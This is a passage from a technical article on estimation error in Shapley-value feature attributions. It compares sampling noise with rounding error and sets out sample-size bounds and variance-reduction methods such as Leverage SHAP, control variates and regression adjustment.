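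The table assumes independent errors, but KernelSHAP's scores must add up to a fixed total, so their errors must add up to zero. If one score is too high, the others together are too low by the same amount. When all $n$ scores have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, that correlation is $-1/(n-1)$, which is −1 for two features, −0.5 for three and only −0.11 for ten.

The order sampling used in iml does not fix the total in this way, because the total also depends on which background rows are sampled. In Främling's example, the two features vary independently over the grid, so their errors are uncorrelated.

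With a fixed value function, order sampling also keeps errors within groups of interacting features. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that if the value function is a sum of separate parts, each with its own features, the scores within each part add up to the right total after a single order. KernelSHAP lacks this property. In one of their five-feature examples, the first two features interact only with each other. Order sampling with one order and its reverse gave the first feature its exact score of −0.8153, while KernelSHAP with 100 pairs of coalitions gave −0.8593. Interactions among the other three features had affected the KernelSHAP score.

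Correlations matter for comparing two scores, since

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\phi_1, \hat\phi_2)$$

In the exclusive-or example, the two errors are always equal and opposite, so with 100 orders the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.20. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.14.

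*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which applies Shapley values to choice experiments simulated with language models, avoids this mistake by subtracting the two contributions within each sampled order before calculating the standard error. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) estimates the error for all features together. It calculates a covariance matrix from the sampled orders, simulates normal errors with that matrix and reports a high quantile of their size as the likely error.

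### How a bar chart hides the size of the noise

The plotting software stretches the axis to fit the largest score, so the bar for $x_2$ in Främling's chart for (0.5, 0.5) takes up most of the space on its side, although its score is only −0.021. The bar for $x_1$ is a third as long and points the other way. A reader could easily conclude that $x_2$ lowered the output and $x_1$ partly made up for it.

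On a chart like this, each bar's length depends only on the ratio of its score to the largest score. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 draws would make the noise ten times smaller, but the bars would be just as long on average. Only their directions and relative lengths would change from run to run, as Främling found in 2023, when he called such charts misleading.

An axis with a fixed range avoids the problem. The linear function's output goes from 0 to 1, so on an axis from −1 to 1 the longer bar would cover about 1% of the width and the shorter one would be almost invisible. Error bars would help too, because on either axis they would be about as long as the bars.

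## How does sampling noise differ from numerical imprecision?

Sampling noise comes from random draws, changes from run to run and shrinks as the number of samples grows. Numerical imprecision comes from calculating with a limited number of digits, or from replacing an integral with a sum over fixed points. It is usually the same on every run, and more random draws do not reduce it. In Främling's linear example, sampling noise is around 0.02 and rounding error around $10^{-16}$. But some algorithms for deep decision trees can magnify rounding error until it is as large as the scores.

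### How large is a rounding error?

Most scientific software uses double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding changes a number by at most $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ of its size. Neural networks often use formats with fewer digits. The table compares the standard error of the score for $x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5) with the largest rounding error in a single output between 0.5 and 1.

| Source of error | Size | Does it change between runs? | What reduces it? |
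|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 100 draws | 0.021 | Yes | More draws |
| Sampling, 10,000 draws | 0.0021 | Yes | More draws |
| Rounding, double precision | $6 \times 10^{-17}$ | Rarely | More digits |
| Rounding, single precision | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | Rarely | More digits |
| Rounding, bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 0.002 | Rarely | More digits |

Sampling would need about $4.5 \times 10^{30}$ draws to reduce its standard error to $10^{-16}$. With bfloat16, however, rounding error is about as large as the sampling noise from 10,000 draws.

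Rounding error can change between runs if the order of operations changes. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order from run to run, so the last digits of the sum can vary.

Subtracting two nearly equal numbers makes the relative error much larger. If rounding changes each number by at most a fraction $u$ of its size, then

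$$\text{relative error of } (a - b) \;\le\; u\,\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a - b|}$$

Suppose an apartment's predicted price rises from €300,000 to €300,000.05 when a feature joins the coalition. In single precision, the available numbers near 300,000 are 0.03125 apart, so the computer stores the second price as €300,000.0625. That price is wrong by less than one part in 20 million, but the computed increase is €0.0625 instead of €0.05, which is 25% too large. In double precision, the error would be less than €$3 \times 10^{-11}$.

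Under paired evaluation, an unused feature still scores exactly zero, because rounding changes both outputs in the same way.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, give a result that limits how much rounding a model's outputs can change its Shapley values. If the outputs of two models never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, neither do their coalition values, provided that absent features take their values from a baseline or from background data. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between coalition values, so it differs by at most $2\varepsilon$ between the two models. Lin and colleagues studied changes to models, and rounding a model's outputs is one such change. The bound does not cover rounding in the calculations that turn coalition values into scores.

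### How contextual influence avoids most sampling noise

Främling attributed the deviations in his contextual influence scores to numerical imprecision. He defines the score as

$$\phi = (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \times CI \times (CU - 0.5)$$

$CI$ is contextual importance, $CU$ is contextual utility, and the scale runs from $r_{\min} = -1$ to $r_{\max} = 1$. Let $y$ be the current output, $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ the lowest and highest outputs that the feature can produce while the others stay fixed, and $R$ the model's whole output range. Then

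$$CI = \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{R}, \qquad CU = \frac{y - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}, \qquad \phi = \frac{2y - y_{\min} - y_{\max}}{R}$$

The influence is therefore zero when the current output is halfway between the lowest and the highest. For $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, where $R = 1$, the calculation gives:

| Input | Feature | Lowest and highest output | $CI$ | $CU$ | Contextual influence | Exact Shapley value |
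|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | $x_1$ | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | $x_2$ | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | $x_1$ | 0.56, 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | $x_2$ | 0.21, 0.91 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Contextual influence is twice the Shapley value here because its scale is two units wide. Främling (2024) leaves out this factor in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, and without it the two columns would be identical for this function.

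To find the lowest and highest outputs for a numerical feature, the method's R package tries the current value, both ends of the feature's range, and then random values in between, up to 100 in total. If the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, the extremes are at the ends of the range, so the random values make no difference and the score is exact except for rounding.

Evaluating the formula in double precision produces only a small rounding error. At (0.5, 0.5), the highest output for $x_1$ is 0.6499999999999999 instead of 0.65, and the influence is $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ instead of zero. For $x_2$, the rounding errors cancel and the influence is exactly zero. Främling's table lists both as 0.0, so his explanation is plausible for this function.

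### Where contextual influence can go wrong

If the highest or lowest output lies inside the range, the software has to find it by random sampling. It can miss the extreme but cannot overshoot it, so the estimated output range is never too wide, apart from rounding. If the model's whole output range is known, contextual importance can therefore be too low but not too high. Missing the maximum makes the influence too high, and missing the minimum makes it too low.

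Främling's results for another function appear to contain such an error. The function is $y = \sin(r)/r$ with $r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, and the input is (−7.5, −1.5). When $x_1$ varies from −10 to 10, the output is highest at $x_1 = 0$, well inside the range.

| Quantity for $x_1$ | Calculated from the formula | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual importance | 0.725 | 0.724 |
| Contextual utility | 0.391 | 0.392 |
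| Contextual influence | −0.158 | −0.157 |

If the search had found a maximum that was 0.001 too low, that would explain all three published values. Among 97 random values, the closest to zero is typically about 0.1 away, which would lower the maximum by about that much. This small error comes from sampling rather than rounding.

Such errors are spread unevenly around the exact score. For example, the function $f(x) = 4x(1 - x)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, outputs exactly 0.5 at about $x = 0.14645$. This output is halfway between the function's minimum of 0 and maximum of 1, so the influence should be zero. But the random search almost always falls slightly short of the maximum at $x = 0.5$, so the estimated influence is 0.0002 on average. A narrow peak can cause a much larger error. If a function is 1 in one hundredth of the feature's range and 0 elsewhere, 97 random values miss the peak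 in about 38% of runs. In those runs, the feature's estimated importance for an input outside the peak would be zero instead of one.

Contextual influence also measures something different from a Shapley value, since it changes one feature and keeps the others at their current values. For "$x_1$ OR $x_2$" at (1, 1), changing either feature alone has no effect, so both have a contextual importance of zero. Their utility is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Their Shapley values were 1/8 each in the earlier example.

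The two methods can also give different results for a linear function. If the background values of $x_2$ averaged 0.8 rather than 0.5, the Shapley value of $x_2$ would be zero when $x_2 = 0.8$, but its contextual influence would still be 0.42. The stability of contextual influence is therefore not evidence that it estimates Shapley values more accurately.

### Replacing random draws with fixed steps

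Integrated Gradients, an attribution method for neural networks, also needs an approximation, but usually not a random one. It follows a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the input $x$ and averages the gradient, the rate at which the output $F$ changes with feature $i$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

Software usually evaluates the gradient at equally spaced points. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) also describes a version that picks the points at random.

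We can compare sampling noise and numerical imprecision using $F(x) = x^3 - x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The output is zero at both points, so the exact score is zero, although the model uses the feature. The gradient along the line between them is $3t^2 - 1$.

| Number of points | Score, points at the end of each step | Score, points in the middle of each step | Standard error, random points |
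|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.096 | −0.001 | 0.22 |
| 256 | 0.0059 | −0.000004 | 0.056 |

With fixed points, the same error appears on every run. Someone who repeated the calculation with 256 end points would always get 0.0059 and might take it for a real effect. Changing the number of points would reveal the error, as would checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is zero here.

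An unused feature has a gradient of zero everywhere, so its score is zero whichever points are sampled. Schut and colleagues prove that this holds for every sample their random method could draw, although the scores from a finite sample may not add up to the right total.

### When rounding errors become large

TreeSHAP and related algorithms calculate Shapley values for decision trees without sampling coalitions. They should be exact, but with very deep trees their rounding errors can be far larger than the sampling noise in Främling's example. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) tests them on an artificial tree with known Shapley values and reports errors of about 1 at a depth of around 50, enough to "dominate completely the results". On a real health data set with smaller trees, different implementations ranked the top ten features differently.

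*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) traces the problem to TreeSHAP combining large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel out. The sizes of these terms grow like binomial coefficients, the largest of which is about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ for 50 features. In double precision, rounding a number of that size can change it by almost 0.008, and the errors accumulate over the leaves of many trees. For a tree of depth 4, the largest coefficient is only 6, so rounding is not a concern.

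Other algorithms have similar problems. According to *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), a faster algorithm called Linear TreeShap inverts a matrix whose condition number (the factor by which it can magnify relative errors) grows exponentially with its size. A better-conditioned matrix avoids this but introduces numbers too small for the computer to represent. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) reports that, for another class of models, interpolation-based methods become unstable at around 50 features.

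Repeating the calculation usually returns the same wrong scores, so it doesn't reveal numerical error. Checking the sum of the scores is more useful, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* measures the error by how far that sum is from its correct value. A feature that no tree splits on isn't part of these calculations, so its score stays exactly zero.

### An error guarantee that leaves out the background data

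Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, avoid interpolation for models whose coalition values are products, or weighted sums of products. In the simplest case, each feature $j$ in a coalition multiplies its value by a factor $u_j$, and absent features leave it unchanged. The Shapley formula then reduces to a single integral:

$$\phi_i = (u_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i}\bigl(1 - t + t\,u_j\bigr)\,dt$$

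QuadraSHAP evaluates this integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum over chosen points. With $d$ features, $d/2$ points (rounded up) give an answer that is exact except for rounding error. Fewer points are often enough, and the method can calculate in advance how many are guaranteed to keep the error below a chosen tolerance. On a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact version took about five minutes per explanation. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, each explanation took 0.36 seconds.

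Suppose two features have factors $u_1 = 3$ and $u_2 = -1$. Feature 1 contributes +2 when it joins first and −2 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is zero. Sampling random orders would give a noisy score, but quadrature gives exactly zero from one point, $t = 0.5$, where the product is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. An unused feature has a factor of 1, so $u_i - 1$ is zero, which makes its score zero without an integral.

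Mohammadi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers neither rounding nor the error from using a small background sample. The sampling error can matter much more. Främling's linear function is a sum of products, so QuadraSHAP could explain it. But with 100 randomly chosen background rows, the score for $x_2$ would have a standard error of 0.021, which is 21,000 times the tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The guarantee applies only to the comparison with those 100 rows, not with the whole population.

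### Fixed seeds and fixed background sets

Fixing the random seed, the starting number for the software's random number generator, makes sampling error look like numerical imprecision because the error is then the same in every run. This doesn't make the error smaller, and repeating the run with the same seed gives no new information about it.

A fixed background set has a similar effect. If it contains only some of the available rows, the scores may be exact for that set but wrong for the full data. Whether this counts as an error depends on the intended comparison. If a bank wants to compare an applicant with 100 particular customers, using only those rows adds no sampling error, but if it wants a comparison with all its customers, choosing only 100 of them does.

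Using the same rows for every input also gives the scores a shared error. In a linear model, the error for feature $j$ is

$$\hat\phi_j - \phi_j = w_j\left(\mathbb{E}[X_j] - \bar z_j\right)$$

which does not depend on the input. Främling's sampled rows for (0.5, 0.5) averaged about 0.530 in $x_2$. With the same rows, the score at (0.7, 0.8) would have been 0.189 instead of the exact 0.21. He published 0.208, so he must have used different draws for that input.

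A shared error can be useful for comparing two applicants because, in a linear model, it cancels out of the difference between their scores, leaving exactly $w_j$ times the difference in their feature values. But it does not average out over many applicants. If 1,000 scores for $x_2$ are each 0.021 too low, their average is also 0.021 too low. With new background rows for each applicant, the average would have a standard error of only 0.0007. Measuring how much a fixed set of background rows affects the scores requires repeating the calculation with another set.

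### When the model's own output is random

Paired evaluation gives an unused feature a score of exactly zero only if the model returns the same output for the same input. A language model that generates text by random sampling does not. Even if a word in the prompt has no effect on the probabilities of the possible answers, the answers with and without it can differ by chance. If the output has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the two evaluations are independent, the standard error for an unused word is

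$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}$$

Suppose the model answers "yes" (counted as 1) half the time and "no" (counted as 0) the other half. Then $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the unused word's score, averaged over 100 paired differences, has a standard error of 0.07. This error is sampling noise because more draws would reduce it.

*llmSHAP* (2025) describes a method that makes results repeatable by storing each generated output and reusing it whenever the same coalition comes up again. The value function is then deterministic, and its Shapley values satisfy the usual axioms, but only for the stored answers. If the model happened to output "yes" when a word was left out and "no" when it was included, the word has an effect in the stored data even if it doesn't change the model's output probabilities.

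The error from stored answers does not shrink as we sample more orders. For $n$ features with one independent answer per coalition, the exact calculation from the stored answers gives an unused feature a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}^{-1}}$$

With four words and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.29. Storing the average of 25 answers for each coalition would reduce it to 0.06.

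Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, prove a bound that separates the two kinds of error. Their method scores sentences to decide which ones to pass to a language model, using a small neural network as the value function. Suppose that all coalition values lie between 0 and $B$, and that the network is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. After $M$ random orders, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every score satisfies

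$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2\varepsilon$$

For ten sentences, $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is 0.49 with 50 orders and 0.049 with 5,000. If the network's error can be as large as 0.05, the second term can add as much as 0.1, however many orders we sample.

Musco and Witter (2024) tested this kind of error in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. They added normally distributed noise, with standard deviations from 0.0005 to 1, to the coalition values of models trained on eight data sets, and compared two versions of KernelSHAP with their own variant, Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP was the most accurate on every data set when the standard deviation was 0.1 or less. At 0.5 and above, most of the error came from the noise, and Leverage SHAP no longer had a consistent advantage over the better version of KernelSHAP.

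The clearest case was the Iris data set, which has four features and therefore only 16 coalitions. The sample budget covered all of them, so the added noise alone determined the error. Without added noise, the median relative squared error was about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Its square root, about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, is closer to single than to double precision, probably because the tree software returns its predictions in single precision.

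If each of the 16 values has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the formula for stored answers gives every score a standard error of about 0.006. An unused feature's score has this error too, because the coalitions with and without the feature receive different noise. Musco and Witter combined the errors of all features into one number, so their results do not show how much an unused feature was affected.

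## How many samples does a reliable score need?

The standard error of a sampled score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws, and gaining one more decimal place takes a hundred times as many. For the feature with weight 0.7 in Främling's example, getting a score accurate to within 0.01 takes about 1,725 draws, while the iml package makes 100 by default. Several methods give more precise scores with the same number of model runs, but not all of them keep an unused feature's score at exactly zero.

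### Choosing a sample size

If order-sampling scores are roughly normal, 95% of them fall within $1.96 \times \mathrm{sd}/\sqrt{M}$ of the exact score, where sd is the standard deviation of a single difference. Setting this distance equal to the largest acceptable error, called the margin here, and solving for $M$ gives

$$M = \left(\frac{1.96 \times \mathrm{sd}}{\text{margin}}\right)^2$$

For $x_2$ in $y = 0.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 × 0.303, or 0.212. A margin of 0.01 takes about 1,725 draws, and a margin of 0.001 takes about 172,500. The differences for $x_1$ vary less, so 317 draws are enough for a margin of 0.01.

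The margin should be well below the smallest score that would matter to a reader. If a bank considers a contribution of one percentage point (0.01) worth mentioning, a margin of 0.01 is too wide, because a feature with no effect could score close to that by chance. A margin of 0.005 takes about 6,900 draws.

The formula also covers only one score at a time. Suppose ten features all have differences as variable as those of $x_2$, with independent errors. To keep all ten scores within 0.01 in 95% of runs, we have to replace 1.96 with 2.80 and take about 3,520 draws. With a hundred features, we need about 5,400 draws.

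In practice, the standard deviation is unknown and has to be estimated from a pilot run. The iml package returns a variance with each score, and the standard deviation is its square root. For $x_2$, a pilot of 100 draws estimates the required number of draws with a standard error of about 9%, which is good enough for planning.

A pilot can also fail completely. In the earlier fraud example, 100 draws usually miss the one background row that matters, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives zero as the number of draws needed.

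### Guarantees that do not assume a normal distribution

Maleki and colleagues give two formulas that hold for any finite number of draws. Let $\varepsilon$ be the margin and $\delta$ the accepted probability of exceeding it. If the variance $\sigma^2$ of the differences is known, Chebyshev's inequality gives the first formula. If only their range $r$ is known, from the smallest possible difference to the largest, Hoeffding's inequality gives the second:

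$$M \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad M \ge \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The differences for $x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5) lie between −0.35 and 0.35, so $r$ is 0.7. For a margin of 0.01, the formulas give:

| Method | What it uses | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Standard deviation | 1,725 | 2,980 |
| Chebyshev | Standard deviation | 8,980 | 44,900 |
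| Hoeffding | Range | 9,040 | 12,980 |

Hoeffding's inequality requires more than five times as many samples for 95% confidence as the normal approximation. Its guarantee has to cover the most variable distribution with the same range, in which half the differences are −0.35 and half are 0.35. That distribution's standard deviation is 0.35 instead of 0.212, which raises the required number by a factor of 2.7. The inequality also overstates how often an average strays far from its mean, which adds a further factor of 1.9.

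Chebyshev's inequality requires about as many draws as Hoeffding's at 95% confidence but many more at 99%, because its requirement is inversely proportional to $\delta$, while Hoeffding's grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$.

A range is often easier to justify than a standard deviation. If a classifier outputs a probability, every difference lies between −1 and 1, so $r$ is at most 2. Hoeffding's formula then gives about 73,800 draws for a margin of 0.01, for any such classifier. In the fraud example the range is 1, and 18,440 draws are enough, even though a short pilot would usually have shown no variation.

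Maleki and colleagues also prove a bound for features that occasionally contribute far more than their Shapley value. This bound grows more slowly with the range, but they do not specify its constants, so we cannot use it to calculate the number of draws needed.

### From draws to model runs

Each draw takes two model runs, so a margin of 0.01 for $x_2$ requires 3,450 runs. Scoring both features the way iml does requires 6,900.

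Going through each order once takes fewer runs. If the software also stores $f(x)$, the last output of every order, $M$ orders of $n$ features take $nM + 1$ runs, or 3,451 in Främling's example. That is still about twice the 1,764 runs of the exact calculation, so sampling makes no sense here at this precision.

With 20 features, sampling becomes worthwhile. Sampling 1,725 orders takes 34,501 runs, or 69,000 if every difference uses two separate runs. At a millisecond per run, 69,000 runs take 69 seconds for one customer and about eight days for 10,000. Maleki and colleagues note that reusing the orders for all features leaves the error bound for each score unchanged, so the total depends on the feature that needs the most draws.

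KernelSHAP evaluates each sampled coalition once, but with a fixed background set, each evaluation takes one model run per background row. With 2,000 coalitions and 100 rows, that is 200,000 runs. LIME takes one run per perturbed copy, regardless of how many features it scores.

### What precision do the defaults give?

By default, iml makes 100 draws per feature and lime makes 5,000 perturbed copies. KernelSHAP in the Python library shap has long defaulted to 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. With eleven or fewer features, this covers every coalition, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of background rows.

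The R package shapr mainly estimates conditional Shapley values, which take dependence between features into account, but it can also treat features as independent. By default, it uses 1,000 random samples to estimate each coalition's value, and it includes all coalitions if there are five features or fewer (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, *shapr*, 2025). With more features, it adds coalitions in stages until the scores seem stable.

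The table applies these defaults to $x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5), where the exact Shapley value is zero. The margins are calculated from the formulas, not measured.

| Package | Default budget | 95% margin for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| iml | 100 draws | ±0.042, or up to ±0.059 if it first takes a random subsample |
| lime | 5,000 perturbed copies | ±0.014, but around roughly −0.10 instead of zero |
| shap (KernelSHAP) | All coalitions | ±0.042 with 100 random background rows, exact with the whole grid |
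| shapr, assuming independence | All coalitions, 1,000 random rows for each | ±0.007 |

With 100 random rows, shap is no more precise than iml here, although it evaluates every coalition.

For shapr, the margin follows from the Shapley formula for two features. The user supplies the average prediction and the model gives $f(x)$, so only the values of {1} and {2} contain sampling error. The score of $x_2$ includes half of each error, which gives

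$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.7^2}\;\frac{0.303}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.0037$$

The two scores must add up to a fixed total, so the score of $x_1$ has the same standard error even though its weight is less than half as large.

For a feature that the model ignores, LIME needs about 9,300 copies to reach a margin of 0.01, according to the earlier variance formula. More copies would not move the score of $x_2$ away from −0.10.

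### Pairing and stratifying

A user who cannot run the model more times can choose the samples more carefully. The simplest way is antithetic sampling, which follows each feature order with its reverse, or each coalition with its complement. In KernelSHAP, this puts every feature in exactly half of the sampled coalitions.

Musco and Witter tested their own estimator with and without this pairing. At every sample size they tried, pairing reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more. Squared error normally halves when the number of samples doubles, so achieving the same reduction without pairing would take roughly four times as many samples or more.

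Stratified sampling divides the possible draws into groups and samples each group separately. Maleki and colleagues propose it for Shapley values, and coalition size is a natural way to form the groups. In the earlier three-feature example, the value is 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 always contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins last. Its contribution varies only when it joins second, depending on whether feature 2 or feature 3 came before it.

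With 100 ordinary draws, the standard error for feature 1 is 0.050. If a third of the draws go to each position, it falls to 0.029, because two of the three positions have no variation. If the first and last positions get one draw each and the middle position gets the other 98, it falls to 0.017. Ordinary sampling would need almost nine times as many draws to match that. In a real model, the software would first have to estimate which positions vary most.

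For Främling's linear function, one would have to stratify the background rows instead of the coalitions. If 105 draws used each of the 21 possible values of $x_2$ five times, the positive and negative differences would cancel exactly.

### Better coalitions and weights for KernelSHAP

The shap library combines pairing with a form of stratification. Olsen and Jullum explain that it includes all coalitions of a given size, together with their complements, once the budget is large enough that we would expect random sampling to find them all. With ten features and a budget of 100 coalitions, it includes all 20 coalitions that contain one or nine features and samples the other 80 at random from the remaining sizes. A budget of 268 is enough to also include all coalitions with two or eight features, and the error drops noticeably at that point.

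Olsen and Jullum also found that version 0.46.0 did not pair coalitions containing exactly half the features, which exist only when the number of features is even. They could not tell whether this was deliberate. Pairing these coalitions reduced the error.

Their main improvement concerns the weights. KernelSHAP usually weights a sampled coalition by how often it came up, so two coalitions of the same size can get different weights by luck. Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. For unpaired sampling with $L$ draws, the weight is proportional to

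$$\frac{p_S}{1 - (1 - p_S)^L}$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of drawing coalition $S$. With ten features, a particular coalition of one is 70 times as likely to come up as a particular coalition of five. But after 100 draws, a coalition of one that has come up at all has done so 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.0 times for a coalition of five. The corrected weights therefore differ by a factor of only about 2.2.

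They tested the weights on three models: a boosted tree model with 10 simulated features, a linear model with 20, and a random forest that predicts red wine ratings from 11 chemical measurements. They repeated the sampling 500 times for the boosted tree and random forest models and 150 times for the linear model. Combined with full pairing and the library's stratification, the corrected weights needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than shap's method to reach the same accuracy.

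The wine data also give an idea of how many coalitions real models need. A typical score was about 0.04 in size. The improved method needed about 800 of the 2,048 coalitions to bring the average error down to 0.003, and about 1,500 to bring it down to 0.001. The charts for three example wines already looked close to the exact ones at 100 or 200 coalitions, but this is little evidence that the scores near zero were accurate. The scores were conditional Shapley values, whose exact values can be nonzero even for features the model doesn't use.

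Musco and Witter change how often each coalition comes up. In regression, an observation's leverage measures how strongly it can affect the fit, and sampling in proportion to leverage tends to preserve the result of the full regression. Calculating leverage normally requires the whole data set, which here would mean all $2^n$ coalitions. Musco and Witter proved that the leverage of a coalition in the Shapley regression is simply

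$$\binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

so the method, Leverage SHAP, only has to pick a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, 22% of its draws contain one feature or nine, compared with 39% in KernelSHAP.

They also proved that the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The error bound is proportional to the part of the coalition values that no additive function can fit.

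Musco and Witter tested the methods on boosted tree models for eight data sets, because exact scores can be computed for trees. They ran each method 100 times at budgets from 5 to 160 model evaluations per feature. At ten per feature, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of shap's KernelSHAP on average. On the Adult income data, the mean squared error divided by the sum of the squared scores was 0.060 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.010 for shap's version and 0.004 for Leverage SHAP, so most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP came from techniques that the shap library already used.

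### Using a simpler model to remove noise

Another approach is to also explain a simpler model whose exact scores are known, using the same random draws. The software can then calculate the simpler model's sampling errors and subtract them from the original model's scores. Statisticians call this method control variates.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, use a linear or quadratic approximation of the model around the input. Let $\hat g_j$ be the approximation's sampled score for feature $j$ and $g_j$ its exact score. The corrected score is

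$$\tilde\phi_j = \hat\phi_j - c\,(\hat g_j - g_j)$$

With the best choice of $c$, the variance is $1 - \rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sampled scores. A correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance, the same reduction as taking ten times as many draws.

For Främling's linear function, the approximation is the function itself, so both sampled scores contain the same error. The correction removes all of that error if the feature means are known. A single draw for $x_2$ at (0.5, 0.5) might give −0.28, but the corrected score would be zero.

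Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on one simulated and four real data sets. For each model, they estimated the scores of 40 inputs 50 times each, with 1,000 coalitions per estimate. For random forests, whose outputs change in steps and have no useful derivatives, they measured how the output changed when each numerical feature moved by one standard deviation. In the best cases, the variance of the scores fell by as much as 90% for dozens of features.

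The approximation can be poor if the model behaves very differently far from the input. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, instead train a simpler model $g$ on the sampled coalitions. Shapley values are additive, so

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$$

The software calculates the Shapley values of the simpler model $g$ exactly and estimates those of $v - g$ from random coalitions. If $g$ fits well, $v - g$ is small, and so is the noise in the estimates. The simpler model can be linear or a set of boosted trees.

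Training $g$ and estimating the correction on the same coalitions would bias the scores, because $g$ fits those coalitions better than others. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts. They train $g$ on nine and estimate the correction on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been used once for the correction, and average the results. This technique, called cross-fitting, makes the scores unbiased but takes longer. With trees, training once on the whole sample was 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast.

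Their benchmark covers eight data sets, with ten runs per method. At 40 evaluations per feature, the mean errors were:

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Order sampling (Permutation SHAP) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP, shap's version | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Regression adjustment, linear | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Regression adjustment, trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

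The tree version had 11 times lower squared error than order sampling and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. The linear version did no better than Leverage SHAP, so the gain came from the trees' ability to represent interactions.

For data sets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained random forests, which probably favours a method that imitates the model with trees. For smaller data sets they explained neural networks, and on one of these, Adult, the tree version's error was still 31 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP. The tree version was not always the best method, and with very few samples it did worse than KernelSHAP because the trees had too little data to learn from.

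These percentages measure error across all the scores together, so the relative error in a small score can be much larger. Suppose a model has ten features, one with a score of 1 and nine with scores near zero. An overall error of 1.2% then corresponds to a typical error of 0.004 per feature. That hardly matters for the large score, but a score of 0.003 could easily be noise.

### Which methods keep unused features at zero?

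Whether an unused feature scores zero depends mainly on whether the method still uses paired evaluation, so a lower average error does not guarantee a zero score. The table assumes a fixed background set for the regression methods and a model that always returns the same output for the same input.

| Method | Score of an unused feature |
|---|---|
| Order sampling with reversed orders | Exactly zero |
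| Order sampling, stratified by coalition size | Exactly zero |
| Order sampling with control variates | Exactly zero |
| KernelSHAP with complementary coalitions | Exactly zero if features interact at most in pairs and the sample determines the scores, otherwise noisy |
| Corrected weights, Leverage SHAP | As for KernelSHAP with complementary coalitions |
| KernelSHAP with control variates | Usually noisy, but less so if the approximation is good |
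| Regression adjustment | Usually noisy, but less so if the simpler model fits well |

With order sampling, control variates keep the score at zero for a feature the model doesn't use. The model's derivative with respect to that feature is zero, so the approximation used as the control variate doesn't depend on the feature either, and the correction is zero.

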